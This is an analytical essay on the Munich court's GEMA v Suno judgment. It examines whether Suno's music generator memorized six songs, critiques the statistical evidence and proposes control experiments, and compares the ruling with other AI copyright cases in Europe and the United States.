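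The closest match is "Forever Young". Its verse melody descends by thirds from bar to bar, and the output's melody differs by one auxiliary note. The other differences are a few chords, a doubled beat and a missing trumpet solo. The output also matches every note in the verse of "Big in Japan", but this is less remarkable because that verse moves mostly within three neighboring notes, D, E and F. The chorus is better evidence because it has large leaps and a closing triplet, and the output keeps most of it.

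These comparisons mix features the model had to supply with features GEMA had typed in. The judges listed the "artificial, cool" synthesizer sound of "Big in Japan" among the similarities, but the prompt asked for 80s synth pop. The disco prompt accounts for much of the steady bass drum in "Daddy Cool". The lyrics GEMA entered for "Atemlos" show the order of its sections, because the same words repeat with each chorus. This doesn't weaken the finding of infringement, since a user's request doesn't make a copied song less recognizable. But only features absent from the prompt should count as evidence of memorization, namely the pitches, the chords and, for "Atemlos", the key.

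The outputs also sounded like the originals, with similar instruments and, in several cases, a similar tempo. Lund's experiment suggests that such features can persuade people that two compositions match when the notes alone would not. The notation partly protected the judges from this, but they knew throughout which piece was the output and what GEMA said about it.

### From resemblance to memorization

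The judges reasoned by elimination. Suno had trained its model on the songs. The prompts were too simple and open to have determined the music. The outputs were long and complex and matched the songs extensively, so the judges ruled out coincidence, which Suno had not suggested. The remaining explanation was that the model's parameters contained the songs.

The judges connected this reasoning to research on memorization, including work by Carlini and colleagues and *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study of song generators by Roh, Novack and colleagues. *Bob's Confetti* prompted Suno with nonsense lyrics that imitated the sounds, rhymes and cadence of a famous song, and the model often produced music close to the original. The judges took this as a sign that Suno is particularly prone to memorization.

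Suno made three main objections, and the weight of the case rests on how well the court answered them.

**Lyrics constrain the music.** Suno argued that syllables and stresses determine a melody's rhythm and contour, and that entering complete lyrics therefore narrows the model's choices until it produces a similar song. The judges answered that the same words fit a slow ballad or a fast dance song, and that words prescribe no pitches, intervals or chords. They are right about pitch, as the two tunes of "Away in a Manger" illustrate. They are less convincing on rhythm, where they admitted only a limited influence, because identical words partly explain the identical verse rhythm in "Atemlos". Suno's objection therefore removes some of the evidence but leaves the strongest part, because nothing in the lyrics of "Forever Young" would lead a songwriter to write a melody that descends by thirds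 from bar to bar.

**The parameters are too small.** Suno said that its model could not store even 1 percent of the training data, and asked why it would have kept these six songs. The judges replied that GEMA had never claimed that the model stores everything. They could have added that 1 percent of the tens of millions of recordings in the training data is at least a hundred thousand, so the model could store far less than 1 percent and still have kept six hits.

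Suno also gave the court a plausible explanation for why its output can resemble existing songs. It said that training data can contain several versions of a song, which strengthens the link the model learns between the song's title, genre or lyrics and its key, rhythm and other musical features, so a user who enters those details will get output with mostly similar features. Suno presented this as statistical learning, but it also fairly describes how a model memorizes a song.

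**Suno argued that resemblance does not prove a song is stored in the model's parameters.** It reserved the word "regurgitation" for exact copies and said that GEMA had not shown any. It called outputs that merely resemble a training song "memorization effects". The judges rejected Suno's demand for exact copies. Converting audio to tokens deliberately discards detail that people barely hear, so an exact copy would be hard to imagine from any music model.

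Suno also asked for a court expert on whether the model stores the songs. The judges refused, partly because they saw it as a legal question whether weights amount to a copy. It is, but how the model processes "Atemlos" compared with a song it wasn't trained on is a factual question. The judges themselves mentioned that researchers can measure how confidently a model produces a passage. An expert with access to Suno's parameters could have measured this, and the court had already issued secrecy orders in the case.

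### Auditing the evidence

The prompt counts in the case are easy to misread as hit rates, as if Suno copied "Atemlos" once in 176 attempts and "Mambo No. 5" once in four. The judges came close to reading them this way when they wrote that the public has access to the songs even if only every fourth or 176th input yields a substantially similar piece.

These figures can't show whether Suno's model reproduced the songs often or rarely. Each prompt produced two recordings, so a single infringing recording would be 1 in 352 for "Atemlos" and 1 in 8 for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA says that its other prompts also produced infringing songs, and that it chose the output that documented the infringement most strikingly. If so, the true rate is higher, perhaps much higher. But Suno disputed this, and GEMA did not submit the other outputs for these six songs, so the judges never assessed them. The judges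 also did not report when or why GEMA's staff stopped prompting, or how the prompts were divided between the two versions of the model.

Even if GEMA had found exactly one match for each song, the true match rates would remain uncertain. One hit in 352 recordings is compatible with a rate from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 60, and one hit in 8 with a rate from 0.3 to 53 percent. These ranges are too wide to establish whether the model reproduces "Mambo No. 5" more readily than "Atemlos".

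GEMA lost one of its claims because of the missing outputs. It had argued that Suno makes the songs available on demand, like a streaming service. The judges dismissed this because a user who may need up to 176 prompts can't get the song whenever he chooses. They instead found that Suno infringes a broader right of communication to the public, which only required that many people had access.

They used the same numbers again in their analysis of market harm, where they noted that Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024. But the harm to "Atemlos" depends on how many of those visitors entered its lyrics, which the calculation leaves out. Most presumably did not. GEMA cited YouTube tutorials on making covers of famous songs with Suno, which suggests that the practice was common but doesn't show how common.

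Selection is a more serious problem for a finding of memorization, since the best of 352 recordings will look more like "Atemlos" than a typical one. The strength of the matches helps GEMA here. In the simple model of melody used earlier, two unrelated tunes share twelve notes about once in 35 million pairs. With 24 recordings for "Forever Young", the chance of at least one coincidental match that long rises to about one in 1.5 million, and the actual verse match is longer. The model's percentages are invented, but picking the best of 24 recordings can't plausibly explain a whole verse that matches except for one stray note.

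The six songs are also a selection. GEMA sent Suno 3,779 prompts, and 3,441 of them concerned other works. The judges set these aside as irrelevant. They were irrelevant to whether Suno had copied the six songs, but they would matter a great deal for estimating how much of GEMA's catalog the model has memorized. If GEMA tried several hundred songs and sued over the best matches, the six are extreme cases. GEMA did submit outputs for some other songs that it also considered infringing, so the six were not the only candidates.

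"Rasputin" has a different weakness. The judges acknowledged that part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", but they protected the combination of folk-like verse and new chorus. That is sensible for deciding originality, but it doesn't settle memorization, because the model may have learned the tune from other recordings of the folk song. The folk song has no such chorus, so the chorus should settle the question. However, the output's chorus moves to D major where the original moves to B major, and its melody works like a lower second voice to the original. It still points to "Rasputin", but less strongly than the note-for-note match in "Forever Young" points to that song.

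The evidence for "Daddy Cool" is also weaker than the uniform verdict suggests. Suno's expert considered the strings the most original part, and they came out differently. The sung line did match, but it is short and simple. Its few notes are common, so the match is weak evidence, and its rhythm comes partly from the words. The output is probably still a version of "Daddy Cool", but a tester who had to prove it from the notes alone would want more than one recording.

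### Controls that GEMA could have run

The easiest improvement would have been for an independent musicologist to score all 676 recordings GEMA already had against the six songs, using a rule written down beforehand. That would have shown how often the outputs matched the songs and settled the dispute over the other outputs.

GEMA could next have tested songs that Suno could not have learned. Its members release new music all the time, so its staff could have taken the lyrics of Schlager songs released after version 4, entered each song's lyrics 176 times, and given the closest match among the resulting 352 recordings to the same expert. If he had found a "nearly identical" chorus for these songs as well, Suno's argument about lyrics would have been right. If the closest matches had shared only a rhythm and a chord sequence with the originals, the argument would have failed, and nobody could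 have attributed that result to how the judges heard the music.

New lyrics in the meter of "Atemlos" and new settings of the original words would have tested the same objection in another way. The songwriters would have to come from outside the German-speaking countries, where nearly all musicians know the tune.

The transcriber should not have known which recordings were under suspicion. GEMA's expert worked for one side and had the original next to the output, so small decisions about ornaments and unclear notes could have made the two look more alike. Suno's expert mostly agreed with the result, which makes this less of a concern.

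Only Suno could run the most decisive test, which was to calculate the probability its model assigns to the melody of "Forever Young" or to retrain a smaller model without any version of the song. It instead submitted an expert opinion in which the judges found no supporting facts. A defendant who holds the parameters and offers only general arguments about them shouldn't expect much benefit of the doubt. GEMA had asked the court to require Suno to explain the outputs, since everything between prompt and song happened inside Suno's system.

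These controls would probably have confirmed the judges' findings for at least "Forever Young", "Big in Japan" and "Atemlos". They might have changed the degree of confidence in the findings for "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool", and they would have provided an error rate for the findings on all six songs.

### Do the weights contain a copy?

German law defines a reproduction as any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive directly or indirectly. The Munich judges decided that a memorized song meets this definition because the parameters are stored on servers, some of them in Germany, and a user can make the song audible with a simple prompt. They found it irrelevant that the song exists only as probabilities spread over many parameters. They compared this to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound, and to an image file that scatters the information about a picture throughout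 the file. Suno objected that no "parameter player" exists, but the judges thought Suno's own generator served that purpose.

Unlike a file, which yields the same picture every time, Suno produces "Forever Young" only sometimes. The judges answered that the network is deterministic and that chance enters only afterward, when the system samples from the network's probabilities. But such a model gives some probability to nearly every melody, so with enough luck, sampling would also produce songs that were not in its training data. If being reproducible in principle were enough, the parameters would contain nearly all music, much as Riehl's catalog does.

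The judges avoided this result mainly by speaking of "statistically probable" sequences. A stored song has to be far more probable than a comparable song from outside the training data, as Cooper and colleagues propose. The rate at which the song appears is therefore relevant, even though the judges held that memorization doesn't require the same output each time. Even a rate of 1 in 352 would be far higher than coincidence would produce.

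The judges found copies of songs in the model's weights and held that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover them. The exception allows copying in order to analyze works for patterns, and the judges held that keeping a song in the model serves no further analysis. Suno also lacked the lawful access that the exception requires, because it had bypassed YouTube's protection.

In November 2025, the same court had reached the same conclusion about text, finding that OpenAI had stored and reproduced song lyrics without a license, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) also describes that ruling as under appeal, so the legal theory behind both cases is still unsettled.

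The evidence against OpenAI was easier to interpret because the lyrics were the output, and a user who asked the chatbot for a song's words supplied almost none of them. In the Suno case, GEMA supplied the lyrics itself, so the court had to separate what the lyrics contributed to the output from what the model contributed.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also from November 2025, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about model weights. It held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because the model does not store or reproduce the works it learned from. The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. Getty had dropped its claims over outputs during the trial, so the London judge did not have to rule on a photograph and a matching output, whereas the Munich judges had six matching pairs. A model can memorize some works and not others,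 as Carlini's 109 images from Stable Diffusion illustrate, so it is unsafe to say in general that a model stores all of the works it learned from or none of them.

### The American cases

The Munich judges also applied American law, because Suno had trained its model in the United States. They left open whether weights count as copies under that law, because Suno had already made copies when it downloaded the songs and prepared the training data. The dispute was therefore about fair use, which the judges decided mainly on the basis of the six outputs. They reasoned that a model that returns a listenable version of "Atemlos" serves the same purpose as the song and can replace it in the market.

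This is how they distinguished two 2025 American rulings that favored AI developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California accepted training on purchased books as fair use, but stressed that the authors had not alleged any infringing outputs. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another California judge ruled for Meta after prompts designed to extract the plaintiffs' books produced no more than 50 words and punctuation marks.

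In tests by Cooper and colleagues, Meta's model had barely memorized Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, unlike the first *Harry Potter* book. If J. K. Rowling had been the plaintiff instead of Kadrey, the evidence about outputs might have looked more like the evidence in Munich. Whether training counts as fair use would then depend partly on whose work the lawyers test. That is a natural basis for a claim about a single song, but an odd one for a rule about a whole model.

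No American suit against Suno rests on evidence quite like GEMA's. Universal and Sony own recordings and use Suno's outputs to show what it trained on, but Suno's admission about its training data makes the outputs less necessary for that purpose. Under the Munich court's reasoning, they could still matter for fair use. GEMA represents composers and publishers, so it could rely on the notes directly and did not have to show that an output captured any actual sound.

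Tony Justice has no output that matches one of his own songs. The Munich judgment doesn't help him much, because all six songs in that case are hits that the training data probably contained in many versions. Testing his own lyrics, with later songs as controls, would be more informative than another example from a famous song.

Jason Isbell's suit and the labels' objections to version 6 raise other issues. GEMA's evidence concerns versions 3.5 and 4 and doesn't show what the newer models have memorized.

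### The appeal

The Munich judgment is not final. Suno must pay damages in an amount still to be set, and the verdict can be appealed to a higher court, according to Claims Journal's *German Court Rules AI Music Firm Suno Broke Copyright Rules* (2026). Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the ruling mischaracterizes its technology and that it was weighing all options, including an appeal. Meanwhile, GEMA may enforce the injunctions if it posts security of 150,000 euros for each.

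The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, expects an appeal to focus on the finding that repeated identical prompts did not steer the outputs. The judges' reasoning on this point is sound because each run starts afresh with the same input and parameters, so the 176th attempt has the same probabilities as the first.

Repetition does raise the chance of finding a good match, and GEMA chose among the results. An appeal would do better to concentrate on the 670 recordings the judges never heard. German appeal courts normally accept the lower court's findings of fact unless they have concrete reasons to doubt them. If they have such reasons, they can hear new evidence, including from the court-appointed expert Suno asked for.
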